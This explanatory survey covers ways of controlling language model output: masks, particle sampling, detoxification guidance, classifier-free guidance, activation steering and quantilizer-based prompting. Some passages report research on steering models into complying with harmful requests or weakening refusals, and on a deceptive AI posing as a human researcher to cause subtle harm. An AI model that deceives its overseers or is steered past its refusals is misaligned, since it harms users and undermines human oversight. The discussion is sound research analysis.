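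But this divergence measures the distance from the base model, not from the exact target. Every permitted answer starts with the same symbols, so the α values for those symbols are the same for all answers and don't change the answers' relative probabilities. In the paper's worked example, the format's only field is for the final answer, and masking comes very close to exact conditioning.

A simpler explanation is that the model has nowhere to work out the answer. In the example, the model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x. With the mask, it answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14. Exact conditioning on that format would probably lead to the same mistake. Writing a draft first gives the model room to reason, and doing so recovered between a third and nearly all of the accuracy lost to the mask.

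### Particle methods for text

Particle methods keep the mask and correct for it with weights. After each token, the sampler multiplies the text's weight by α(h), the share of the base model's probability on tokens the mask allows. In the A and B example, texts that start with A lose 99% of their weight at the second token, and those that start with B lose 1%. The ESS of a large batch is then about half its size. If a text has ten such choices and the sampler applies the weights only at the end, a thousand masked texts have an ESS of about one. Resampling after each choice keeps the weights from degenerating.

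*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten particles on four tasks: writing formal goals for a planning problem, molecules in chemical notation, database queries and data-analysis programs. The full method also ran slower checks on unfinished texts, such as simulating the plan or executing the program so far. The scores are accuracies, except for molecules, which are scored on how drug-like they are.

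| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Database queries | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.531 | 0.213 |
| Mask | 0.086 | 0.189 | 0.559 | – |
| Mask and weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.597 | – |
| Mask and slow checks at the end | 0.289 | 0.392 | 0.581 | – |
| Full particle method | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.620 | 0.407 |

Correcting the mask with weights alone raised the score by about 0.04 on molecules and queries and not at all on planning goals. Loula and colleagues suggest that masking may distort these tasks less than it distorts ordinary prose. The slow checks account for much of the remaining gain, but they also change the target by defining a good answer more strictly. With the same checks in place, adding weights and resampling raised the score by another 0.13 on planning goals, 0.19 on molecules and 0.04 on queries.

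Loula and colleagues also estimated how close each method came to the exact target, using one representative problem per task. Methods without the weight correction were significantly further from the target in all four tasks. Resampling brought the outputs significantly closer for planning goals and data analysis, but not for the other two tasks.

Ten or twenty particles drawn from the base model are too few if the target is far from what that model usually writes. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) required sentences to match a complete grammatical diagram, with every part of speech specified. On an F1 scale where 100 is a perfect match, GPT-2 Large scored 12 without control and 28 with 20 particles drawn from the base model. The score rose to about 93 with only six particles when the sampler proposed words that suited the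 required parts of speech.

The better proposal made GPT-2's sentences repetitive because it restricted the vocabulary. The base model still gave these sentences a higher average probability than its uncontrolled ones, so perplexity would not have revealed the repetition. Xefteri and colleagues also point out that adding particles will not recover a sentence in the target that the proposal can never produce.

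*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Hoover Vigly and colleagues, 2026) used particles to make a chatbot practise particular constructions with language learners, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in -ing. The share of replies containing the required construction rose from 58% to 98% for a model with half a billion parameters. The system returns the particle with the highest weight instead of drawing one in proportion to weight, so its replies need not follow the exact target, though this may not matter to a learner who needs one good sentence.

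Particle methods do not always improve accuracy. In a test with ten particles, *GrammarRL* (2026) reports a score of 0.236 for the full particle method on one task, against 0.339 for greedy decoding, which takes the most probable permitted token each time. Sampling closer to the target does not guarantee higher accuracy, because even a perfect sampler returns the model's less likely answers as often as the model itself would, and many of those are wrong.

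### Guiding a model away from toxic text

Toxicity is a matter of degree, so researchers have mostly used soft guidance against it instead of masks. *GeDi* (2020) introduced one of the best-known methods, which uses a small language model trained on labelled text to write in either a toxic or a non-toxic style. GeDi compares how likely the small model is to write the text so far plus a candidate token in each style, and uses this to estimate the probability that the text is non-toxic. It then multiplies the token's base probability by a power of that estimate. Given a prompt that GPT-2 completed with a curse word, the guided model wrote "Do I look like I give a good impression?"

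GeDi's rule would be exact if the power were 1 and the small model's two styles matched the base model's own toxic and non-toxic texts. A higher power steers the text more strongly, but the rule is then no longer exact.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two additional models, an expert P⁺ trained on non-toxic comments and an anti-expert P⁻ trained on toxic ones. The probability of the next token is proportional to

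p(a | h) × (P⁺(a | h) / P⁻(a | h))^λ,

where the guidance strength λ was 2 in the main tests. The sampler considers only the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the base model's probability. This keeps it from choosing a token that the base model finds absurd, though a long run of individually plausible tokens can still be very unlikely as a whole.

If the two additional models matched the base model's own non-toxic and toxic texts, the ratio P⁺/P⁻ would be proportional to c(ha)/(1 − c(ha)), the odds that the finished text is non-toxic, whereas the exact rule uses the probability c(ha). As with negative prompts in image models, the guidance therefore keeps changing the output long after it is safe. If one token leads to a non-toxic text 99% of the time and another 99.99% of the time, squared odds favour the second by a factor of about 10,000, while the exact rule treats them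 almost equally.

Liu and colleagues tested these methods on 10,000 harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments from the web. For each prompt, they used GPT-2 Large to generate 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, then scored them with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. They measured perplexity with a larger version of GPT-2.

| Method | Average score of the worst continuation | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
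|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The version with only an anti-expert uses the base model as the expert. Its perplexity is higher, plausibly because an anti-expert trained on online comments pushes the text away from the style of comments as well as from toxicity, whereas a matching expert cancels most of the difference in style.

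The first column of percentages counts a prompt if any of its 25 continuations is toxic, so it overstates how often a single continuation is toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, about 3% of single continuations would be toxic without guidance. The exact target would then be very close to the base model, and nearly all of the rise in perplexity would come from sampler error.

A simple filter is also hard to beat on this benchmark. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) sampled up to four continuations from a model with 1.4 billion parameters, stopping when a toxicity classifier rated one as almost certainly harmless. If none passed, they kept the one rated least toxic. The share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 44% to 5%. PPLM, a guidance method that adjusts the network's internal values at each step,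 reduced it only to 25%. On toxic prompts, the filter reduced the share from 87% to 31%, and PPLM reduced it to 76%.

### The cost to minority groups

Welbl and colleagues found that removing toxic documents from the training data raised the model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity), especially on text about or by marginalised groups. The models in this comparison were trained on filtered data, so the result doesn't directly measure the effect of guidance during generation. They also found that after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the classifier about the texts it still scored as toxic.

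*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) similarly reports that detoxification raised perplexity more on African American English and on text that mentions minority identities than on White-aligned English. Human ratings of the generated text showed the same trend. The paper attributes the problem to toxicity datasets in which the dialect and the identity mentions correlate with toxic labels, so detoxification steers text away from both.

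Exact conditioning would inherit this bias from the classifier, but strong guidance can make it far worse. Suppose a classifier passes 98% of the texts that follow one word but only 60% of the equally harmless texts that follow a word for a minority group. Exact conditioning reduces the second word's frequency relative to the first by about 40%. Guidance by squared odds reduces that relative frequency by a factor of about a thousand.

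### Detoxification in newer work

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) tests newer open models, including Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2-2B, in versions without safety training. It compares its own method with SASA and RAD, which reweight the next token by a toxicity score. With both, stronger guidance still lowers toxicity but raises perplexity. The paper reruns every method it compares because Perspective API has changed over time, so old scores are not comparable with new ones.

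This problem affects a results table in *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025). The table's figures for GeDi and DExperts are identical to those from 2021, but in it unguided GPT-2 Large produces a toxic continuation for 25% of prompts instead of 52%. The fair comparison is between the new methods and the new baseline. The paper's method, LTLA, reduced the share from 25.4% to 1.5%, while perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 29.8. An earlier method, TRACE, did almost as well.

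Both methods approximate the exact rule using a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text for which a computer can calculate the average over all possible endings. They use this average as their estimate of c. The small rise in perplexity supports the view that much of the damage done by earlier methods was avoidable and came from poor estimates of c and excessive strength.

### Classifier-free guidance for text

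Classifier-free guidance also works on language models. At each step, the sampler computes the next-token probabilities with and without an instruction z, such as a request for polite language, and combines them as

p(a | h)^(1−ω) × p(a | h, z)^ω,

rescaled to add up to one. If we treat z as the constraint in the exact rule, this is proportional to p(a | h) × c(ha)^ω. With ω = 1 it is ordinary sampling with the instruction. With a larger ω it repeats the error of image guidance, because it raises an average to a power when it should average the powers.

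Suppose A and B are equally likely first tokens, and 40% of texts starting with A and 60% of texts starting with B are polite. If every text is either polite or not, the exact target is the same at every strength, and 40% of its texts start with A. With guidance at ω = 5, only 12% do.

Guidance can be exact at any strength. *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* (Peysakhovich and Berman, 2026) describes a 2025 result by Frans and colleagues about policies, which are models that choose actions. The policy learns to act both with and without a label that marks good actions, and guidance then pushes it toward the label. The guided policy is exactly the solution to a policy improvement step, which tilts the original policy toward actions with better expected results.

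Guidance tilts the choice of token a by exactly c(ha)^ω, where c(ha) is the expected result of choosing a if the model then continues without guidance. If guidance also affects the later tokens, the probabilities of the possible endings change and the tilt is no longer exact for the whole text. Guidance with ω above 1 can therefore sample its tilted distribution exactly for a one-word answer such as yes or no, but generally not for a paragraph.

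Peysakhovich and Berman extend the idea from a single label to any reward that depends on several properties of the output. Their method averages the guidance terms for many combinations of properties, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. They justify it with an inequality in which the average never exceeds the logarithm of the correct tilt. The inequality requires positive weights that add up to one, but the rewards in their experiments are standardised and include negative values, so the bound doesn't cover the version they tested.

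In those experiments, a small language model generated molecules for 24 reward functions of the kind that chemists use. Guidance achieved rewards similar to those from many steps of further training, without a loss of variety. Asking the model directly for the ideal combination of properties usually achieved higher rewards than guidance. It did worse on four of the reward functions because the ideal combination required one property to be high and another low when the two normally rise together, and such molecules were rare in the training data.

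## Steering a language model's internal activations

Activation steering changes the internal numbers from which a language model computes next-token probabilities, whereas masks and guidance adjust the probabilities themselves. The model passes each token through a few dozen layers, and after each layer it represents the token by an activation, a vector of several thousand numbers. Many traits of a text, such as honesty or rudeness, correspond roughly to directions in this vector space, so moving activations along one of these directions tends to strengthen the corresponding trait.

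To find the direction, a developer collects pairs of examples that differ in the trait. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, pair two copies of a multiple-choice question that differ only in the letter of the answer. The developer runs the model on both examples in each pair, records the activations h⁺ and h⁻ at one layer, and averages the difference over all N pairs:

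v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻).

While the model generates text, the developer replaces each activation h at that layer with

h + m v,

where m is the guidance strength. A negative m weakens the trait. One or two hundred pairs are often enough, and the addition takes almost no extra computation.

### No target distribution and no weights

Steering comes close to reweighting only when the steering vector is added after the last layer. There, the model scores each token a as w_a · h, where h is the activation and w_a is a fixed vector for that token, and exponentiates the scores to get probabilities. Adding m v to h multiplies each token's probability by exp(m w_a · v), apart from rescaling. This is an exponential tilt, but each token's factor is the same in every context, whereas the exact rule for text depends on how the text is likely to end.

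Developers usually add the vector much earlier, for example at layer 15 of 32. The remaining layers then transform the altered activation in complicated ways, so the effect on each token depends on the context and on m. Nobody has specified what distribution steered text should follow, so there is no exact way to judge whether a given text is on-distribution.

Steering also gives the later layers inputs unlike those they had in training. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. A model with a limited context length accepts only finitely many prompts, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and steering has essentially no chance of moving an activation from one of these points to another.

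This theorem is little evidence of damage, because it also applies to a push too small to change a single word. Different activations can also lead to the same text, so a prompt might reproduce a steered model's answer word for word. The experiments are more informative. Mishra and colleagues tried to reconstruct prompts from steered activations in three open models, but even the closest candidates were far from those activations and did not reproduce the steered answers.

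Steering also does not measure how unlikely its changes were under the base model. A developer could calculate this afterwards by scoring each steered text under both models, then give each text an importance weight for some target, such as the base model restricted to safe texts. But if the KL divergence of the target from the steered model is 0.1 nats per token, it reaches 25.6 nats for a 256-token answer, and importance sampling would need roughly 130 billion samples. Studies of steering that use the unsteered model's probabilities generally compute only the steered text's perplexity or its logarithm, the cross-entropy.

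### The activation manifold

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why steering succeeds at low strength and fails at high strength. It assumes that, for inputs the model handles well, the activations at a given layer lie on or near a thin surface, the activation manifold. A small push moves an activation to a nearby point where the trait is stronger, but a large push moves it off the surface, and the later layers can no longer decode it reliably.

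To test this, they take a question with two prepared answers, one that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite. Preference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Utility is the log-odds of their combined probability, and is meant to capture whether the model can still do the task at all. Both depend on a validity-decay term,

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−k),

where m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold, L sets how quickly validity falls, and k sets the shape of the tail. The predicted curves are

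preference = (αm + β) D(m) + b,

utility = β′ D(m) + b′.

If m₀ = 0, L = 4, k = 1 and both β and b are zero, preference is proportional to m/(1 + m²/4), which peaks at m = 2. Preference is the same at m = 4 as at m = 1, but D falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Steering at m = 4 therefore produces no more of the trait than steering at m = 1, and it makes the model much less reliable.

Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on three sets of questions. For steering vectors, R², the share of the variation that a curve explains, was 0.93 to 0.99 for preference and 0.97 to 0.99 for utility. Small trained changes to the models' weights produced similar curves, with R² of at least 0.83.

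The close fit is weak evidence for a manifold. D has six constants, with separate sets for positive and negative m, and the preference curve adds three more. Many smooth curves that rise and level off would fit that well, and the fit doesn't measure any activation's distance from a surface. The formula can also conflict with its own assumption that validity is highest without steering, because D peaks at m₀, which the fit may place at a nonzero m. Utility measures how probable two prepared answers are, so a steered model that wrote a fluent but different answer would score badly.

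*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives more direct support. It fits a surface through the model's ordinary activations on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving the activations along that surface shifted the answers smoothly from one day to the next and kept them close to the answer distributions the model produces without steering. Moving the activations in a straight line, as ordinary steering does, took the answers far from those distributions. Days of the week have an obvious order, though, and fitting a comparable surface for honesty would be much harder.

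### Coherence against strength

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured the decline in coherence by steering Qwen3.5-27B on 313 prompts at several strengths. Another language model scored each answer's coherence from 0 to 100, and answers above 50 counted as coherent.

| Strength | Coherent answers | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 | 94 |
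| 3 | 63 of 313 | 26 |
| 5 | 4 of 313 | 4 |

The degenerate answers included repeated formatting markers and almost empty text. Cao and colleagues warn against reading them as refusals. A safety test that counted only harmful answers would give the model at strength 5 an excellent score.

These strengths do not carry over to other setups, because the length of v depends on the model, the layer and the examples, and because Cao and colleagues added vectors at 16 layers at once.

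Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impersonations of famous scientists. Mean coherence was 49 under steering, compared with about 88 when they asked for the behaviour in the prompt. Relevance to the question was 44, compared with 79 and 82 for two prompted models. These averages cover all trials, and steering strengths ranged from 1 to 20, so a well-chosen strength would probably do better.

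As steering strength rose, the trait became stronger and then faded, as the formula of Xu and colleagues predicts, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. In image guidance, quality similarly worsens after the match to the prompt has stopped improving. Steering did about as well as prompting on personality traits, with a trait score of 91 against 88 for prompting, but far worse on public figures, with 51 against 89. Imitating Marie Curie requires facts about her life as well as a manner of speaking, and a single steering direction is unlikely to supply those facts.

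Vectors built from more examples tolerated stronger steering before quality collapsed. Averaging removes noise from v, and any remaining noise pushes the activation further in an irrelevant direction as m grows. Training the vector can also help. Xu and colleagues trained one to favour the desired answer while keeping both prepared answers probable. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the trait, instruction-following and fluency, it scored 1.65 on both models, compared with 1.06 and 1.00 for averaged vectors. An earlier training method had already scored 1.56 and 1.64.

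### Steering only the tokens that need it

Adding the same vector to every token also shifts tokens that already show the trait. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) avoid this by steering selectively. Their main tests examined whether steering could counteract a malicious system prompt that told the model to conceal a mistake or to be dismissive toward a distressed user.

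They trained a simple classifier to separate honest from dishonest activations. Let ρ be an activation's position along the honesty direction and t the classifier's dividing line. If ρ is at least t, the activation stays as it is. Otherwise, one method moves it to a fixed position typical of honest answers. The other method, mirroring, moves it by

2α(t − ρ),

so at α = 1 it ends up as far above the line as it was below.

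On Llama-3.3-70B, both selective methods and plain addition raised honesty to between 62 and 77 out of 100, with coherence between 87 and 89. Coherence was high partly because Herbster and colleagues considered only settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence the model had under an honest prompt.

The methods differed more clearly in how well they preserved general ability. Plain addition lowered the scores on all three general benchmarks even at its chosen setting, while mirroring preserved them best. Moving activations to a fixed position worked nearly as well, except when steering Llama toward honesty. There, many activations from neutral text fell near or below the dividing line, so the method steered text that had nothing to do with honesty. Mirroring probably did less harm because it barely moves an activation just below the line, while the other method moves it all the way to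 the fixed position.

The honesty direction also worked outside the setting where it was found. On MASK, a standard honesty test, the model's score rose from 54% to 81% with the fixed position and to 76% with mirroring.

This study comes closer than most to having a target distribution, because the unsteered model with an honest prompt shows what the answers should look like. Herbster and colleagues scored steered answers under that model and measured how similar they were in meaning to its own answers, but neither measure would detect a loss of variety.

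### Turning the activation instead of lengthening it

Most current models rescale activations before each main computation, so an activation's direction matters more than its length. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, therefore rotate activations. They choose a plane that contains the trait direction b₁ and a perpendicular direction b₂, and take h_P, the part of the activation that lies in the plane. They replace it with

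|h_P| (b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ)

and leave the rest alone. The length stays the same, and the angle θ controls the behaviour. The activation can never move by more than twice the length of h_P, whereas m v has no limit.

Vu and Nguyen rotated activations in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters through a full circle in 10-degree steps, changing only activations that pointed toward the trait being steered. As the angle changed, the models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back again. Scores on six benchmarks stayed nearly level, except for Qwen2.5-3B, which did worse between 160 and 280 degrees. Each benchmark has only 100 questions, so a drop of a few points would be hard to detect. When Vu and Nguyen rotated every activation, both 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text.

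Vu and Nguyen also measured the perplexity of the steered answers under the unsteered model. It stayed near normal for refusals and fell below normal when the model complied with harmful requests. They conclude that harmful answers remain more probable than refusals. That may be true per token, but not for whole answers, since the unsteered model almost always refuses.

An answer's perplexity can look normal even when the unsteered model would almost never give that answer. For example, if the first few words of a harmful answer have a combined probability of one in three million, and the other 200 tokens follow naturally, the improbable opening raises the whole answer's perplexity by only about 8%.

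Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for the least harmful way to reach a given alignment with the trait. Their method, COAST, scales activations to length 1 and chooses the new activation x that minimises

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h),

subject to x having length 1 and the required alignment. The matrix Σ records how strongly ordinary activations extend in each direction, so changes along heavily used directions cost more.

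The tests measured how often steering made a model comply with harmful instructions, and how well the model did on the benchmarks. At equal steering success, COAST was up to 20% more accurate than plain addition. It also steered much more effectively than Vu and Nguyen's rotation, which succeeded less than 10% of the time on Gemma-2-9B. That rotation may therefore have done little damage to benchmark performance partly because it changed the model's behavior so little. COAST slowed generation by 0.9% to 4%.

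Most of the improvement over plain addition seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed. Nguyen and colleagues also tested Slerp, which turns the activation straight toward the trait direction without using Σ. Averaged over all strengths, its accuracy was within 0.4 points of COAST's on each of four models. COAST had higher steering success on three of them, by at most 2.1 points.

COAST's objective also conflicts with the manifold account. Suppose ordinary activations have a mean of zero in two directions, with a standard deviation of 3 in the first and 0.3 in the second. COAST penalizes a one-unit move a hundred times as heavily in the first direction, so it favors the second. But one unit is a third of a standard deviation in the first direction and more than three in the second, so the favored move takes the activation further from its usual range. If leaving that range were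 the main cause of damage, COAST should do clearly worse than Slerp. Perhaps changes in directions where ordinary activations vary little have little effect on the later layers.

### Refusals, long conversations and variety

Steering can also change behaviour unintentionally. Li and colleagues found that steering toward an unrelated trait can weaken a model's refusals. Exact conditioning can make harmful answers at most 1/P(S) times as common, but steering has no such limit, so a developer has to test refusals again for each new vector and strength.

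Most studies of steering test single answers. In a conversation, the model reuses the internal values of earlier tokens to produce each new one, so the effects of steering can build up. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B in 20-turn conversations on five concepts. Under steering with an averaged vector, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck repeating itself. Asking for the concept in the system prompt worked better, but the share still fell from 91% to 71%. The paper's steering method overtook prompting by the twentieth turn.

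Herbster and colleagues tested honesty in five-turn conversations and compassion in ten-turn ones. All three of their methods maintained the desired trait. Mirroring produced the least repetition and plain addition the most. With plain addition, the output also became less coherent in the longer conversations. Neither study went beyond 20 turns, so their results are limited evidence of how an assistant would behave over hours of work.

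Few studies measure how steering affects the variety of a model's answers, and their results conflict. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) used steering to generate examples of bad answers, such as toxic or sycophantic ones, for training safety classifiers. Stronger steering made the answers less varied. Only 41 of 136 steering configurations produced better training data than prompting did, and the best results came from moderate strengths that balanced expression of the trait with coherence and variety.

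*Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) reports that steering often increased variety when models wrote in languages with little training data, but sometimes reduced it, particularly with Gemma-2-27B. Prompts with a few examples may have kept the unsteered texts close to those examples. Garbled text can also score as varied, because one of the paper's measures of variety counts distinct three-character sequences.

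A theoretical result in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests one way steering could reduce the variety of a model's output. As steering strength increases, tokens unrelated to the target trait start to lose probability while related tokens are still gaining it.

Deshpande and colleagues measured variety across answers to 100 different prompts, so a steered model could score well even if it gave nearly the same answer each time it received the same prompt. Detecting this would require many answers to a single prompt from the steered model and an equal number from a reference, such as the model that Herbster and colleagues prompted to be honest.

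## Prompting a predictive model for rare, safe and capable work

Masks, guidance and steering change how a model generates text, but a developer can instead leave the base model and its sampler alone and choose only the prompt. A model trained to predict text should continue a careful expert's half-finished paper much as the expert would, so the right prompt might produce work that is both capable and safe. That safety would come from the training distribution, assuming careful experts rarely write anything dangerous.

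Prompting has no sampler error, because a language model that continues a prompt one token at a time, without further adjustments, samples exactly from its own distribution over texts that begin with that prompt. The difficulties come from what that distribution contains after an unusual prompt.

### A careful expert on request

Adam Jermyn's 2022 post *Conditioning Generative Models* applies the idea to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. One of its prompts begins an interview with Alice, "the world's best alignment researcher". Good answers could come from a helpful and capable Alice, an overconfident Alice who happened to do well, or a deceptive AI playing along. Adding correct proofs of many theorems to the prompt makes the overconfident Alice less likely. To expose the deceptive AI, Jermyn describes worlds in which it would benefit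 from revealing itself, but he concedes that it could still do harm too subtly for anyone to notice.

A second plan is to prompt the model for work that humans did slowly. The prompt describes a world that bans machine learning research in the year 2000, spends 2% of its income on alignment for two thousand years and then publishes a textbook. Jermyn admits that both plans depend heavily on the model staying accurate regardless of the prompt.

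Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) state the proposal most fully in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They compare a language model to a predictor of what a camera will show, where the camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. A prompt then serves as an observation, and the model predicts what text would follow in the situations that could have produced it. They recommend prompts that point to human authors, since an AI author might not be safe, and they consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models.

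A prompt can specify only what an observer would see. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they labelled the same title a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote an introduction promising a full solution. The label made GPT-3.5 more likely to write a document that claims to solve the problem, but not necessarily one that does.

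### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, from a 2016 workshop paper, offer a more formal way to inherit safety from a base distribution D. A q-quantilizer draws at random from the top-scoring fraction q of D, so no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D.

The same factor limits expected harm. If Q is the quantilizer's distribution and cost(a) is never negative, then

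Σ Q(a) cost(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) cost(a).

*New paper* (2015), a summary from MIRI, where Taylor worked, gives the example of a quantilizer that draws from the top 10% and has at most 10 times the expected cost of D. This bound holds even if the cost function is never specified.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when the guarantee applies. Carey splits true performance into a visible score U and a hidden part I that the designer left out. If the average of I under D is at least −k, and I never exceeds c, then the quantilizer's average performance is at least

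(average of U under Q) − k/q − c(1/q − 1).

No strategy that raises probabilities by at most the same factor has a better guarantee. A strategy that might choose an action with zero probability under D has no guarantee.

The limit c on hidden benefits is easy to overlook, but without it only plain imitation of D keeps a guarantee. If half of the base actions do 100 units of hidden good and the other half do 100 units of hidden harm, the base average is zero and D looks harmless. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 could still select exactly the harmful half.

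Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple control tasks with misleading scores. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was scored on leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel and stay upright. Systems trained to maximise the score gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two, including pinball, the only task that met the theorem's conditions.

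### How much room the bound leaves

A language model is a natural base distribution because a developer can prompt it for what a good person would do, draw many answers and keep one of the best. Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (July 2022) argues that this gains little. The table is for a base model that gives a catastrophic answer once in a billion draws.

| q | Draws per answer | Bits of selection | Highest possible rate of catastrophe |
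|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.3 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.000001 | 1 million | 20 | 1 in 1,000 |

If useful work appears once in a million samples, the last row applies. There could be a 63% chance that a thousand such answers include at least one catastrophe. To keep the risk per answer at one in a million, catastrophes would have to be a million times rarer than useful work, or one in a trillion under the base model.

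These rates are upper bounds. If catastrophe is unrelated to the score, the rate stays at one in a billion. Jermyn expects a connection because selection favours powerful authors. Harder selection might produce the work of a biologist more brilliant than any alive, whose well-meant invention makes pandemics easier to engineer, or the work of a deceptive AI posing as that biologist. The number of draws also grows much faster than the benefit, doubling with each extra bit of selection.

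One reply to the post argues that this statistical trade-off is fairly unimportant and that the larger danger is a base distribution that was never safe. The ceiling is the base rate divided by q, so a base rate a thousand times higher than estimated raises it as much as selecting a thousand times harder. But the developer sets q and knows its value, whereas the base rate of catastrophe is nearly impossible to measure. Being 95% confident that it is below one in a billion would require checking about three billion independent samples and finding no catastrophe. The reply seems right about where the greater uncertainty lies, but in the last row of the table the trade-off is severe even with a base rate that most people would call safe.

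The guarantee in Carey's theorem requires a lower limit on how much the score overstates each action's true value, rather than the upper limit described in another reply. The score can overstate a single action's value by any amount, provided that the average overstatement under D is bounded. The practical worry remains, though, because an average that depends on very rare disasters is just as hard to measure as their rate.

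*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution D would come from, and says that stronger selection seems to improve performance while it raises risk, "until (possibly sudden) failure". Over a long task, selection can become stronger than a developer might intend. If a quantilizer chooses each of ten successive actions from the top tenth, it can make a particular sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely as under D. Ranking whole sequences and drawing from the top tenth limits the factor to 10, but it requires generating and scoring complete plans.

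The draws may be avoidable. The first reply suggests training a second model on the selected answers, so that the developer does the selection only once. However, the second model would only approximate the quantilizer, and the 1/q bound doesn't carry over to an approximation. One participant in a comment thread at Forethought, a research organisation, calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

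### Conditions that the training data hardly contains

A better prompt can reduce the need for selection by making useful work more common in the model's output. But the prompt then has to describe a rare situation. The 1/q bound is relative to what the model produces after that prompt, so it has little value if the model has learned that part of its distribution badly.

Training puts little pressure on a predictive model to continue rare prompts accurately. If one training document in a billion matches a prompt, continuing those documents with nonsense, at an extra loss of 1,000 nats each, raises the model's average loss by only a millionth of a nat per document. More generally, if the whole model is within a KL divergence ε of the true text distribution, its continuations of a prompt with probability π can have a KL divergence of as much as ε/π from the true continuations.

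*Beyond Linear Diffusions* (Dharmakeerthi, Wong and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in diffusion models. A conditional diffusion model has to learn a separate score function for each condition x. The squared error of that score, summed over the noise levels, bounds the KL divergence between the model's samples and the correct distribution, up to a constant. When x is rare, the model has few examples with which to reduce this error. In one of the paper's tests, the quantity to predict was 10/X plus random noise, where X had a long upper tail. A standard diffusion model already missed the correct distribution at moderately high values of X, around the 90th percentile.

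Their remedy transforms the data so that extreme cases look alike. It assumes that for large X the outcome takes the form

Y = a(X) + b(X) Z,

where Z has the same distribution whatever X is. The model can then learn one simple shape from all the extreme cases together. On correlated bell curves, this matched the target almost perfectly in the tail where the standard model failed. The success depends on a known rule for extending moderate cases to extreme ones, and no comparable rule connects the writing of ordinary experts to that of someone better than any of them.

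*Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (2023) tested an image model without such a rule. Raising the requested reward from 2 to 10 made the pictures more vivid but lowered their quality. *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) attributes the shortfall in this kind of generation to a difference between the training data's distribution and the one the developer requests.

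Not every new prompt is dangerous. Almost no fifty-word prompt appears in the training data, yet language models continue most of them sensibly because the parts are familiar. For example, a request for a careful proof of a minor lemma combines familiar elements. The prompt about a two-thousand-year ban on machine learning, however, describes a situation in which no real document was written, so the output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

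### What an unusual prompt is evidence of

Even a perfect predictor may give the wrong kind of answer, because the most likely explanation of a prompt may not be the one the user intended. A document titled "The Definitive Alignment Textbook", for example, could be a real textbook or an April Fools' joke. If a prompt describes something improbable enough, the best explanation may be that somebody wrote it as a prompt, and an accurate prediction would then extend the prompt rather than answer it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest labeling training documents with their true dates and web addresses, which makes it harder to confuse a described source with a parody. They also expect companies to solve the problem for commercial reasons, since a model that only extends prompts is of little use.

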